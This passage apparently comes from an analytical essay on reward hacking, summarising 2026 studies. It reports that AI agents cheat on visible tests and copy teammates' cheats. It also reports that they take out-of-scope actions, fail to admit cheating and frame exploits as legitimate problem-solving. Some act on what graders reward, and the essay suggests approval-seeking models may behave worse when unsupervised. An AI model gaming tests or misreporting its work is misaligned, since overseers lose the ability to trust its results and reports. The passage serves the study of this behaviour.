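Other agents' behaviour has an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. An agent that only wanted acceptance might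 well copy an accepted cheat, having seen it work, but should avoid a rejected one. Imitation seems a better explanation for copying rejected cheats, and it is closer to Turner's picture of habits than to a planner's pursuit of reward.

The figures also depend on the detector. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for forbidden or out-of-scope actions in its tests, and treats its rates as lower bounds because the detector may miss some. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in the institute's cybersecurity tests. The US standards agency NIST likewise warns that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. These numbers can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, which come from different tasks and use a different definition.

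Asking the models is not much help, because those that the institute tested often failed to admit that they had cheated, and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is more useful. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding that 72% of cheating episodes include an explicit rationale. But the rationale often presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, which could be a sincere mistake about the task or an excuse. The two versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues examined took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of the targeted tests, but wrote about the grader in only 30% to 32%.

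Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Vaid's experiments offer some support, since they show that cheating carries over between tasks. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem where they had no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had not. But Vaid did not vary the stakes, and the effect of raising them depends on why the model cheats. A careless model may do more damage simply because there is more to damage, while one that seeks approval may behave better under close supervision and worse without it.

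A low rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues also stated the conflicting preferences openly in the prompt and published a few striking examples of the responses. GPT-5.5 identified the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Another model also followed the user's preference, and its stated reason was that the graders would reward this.
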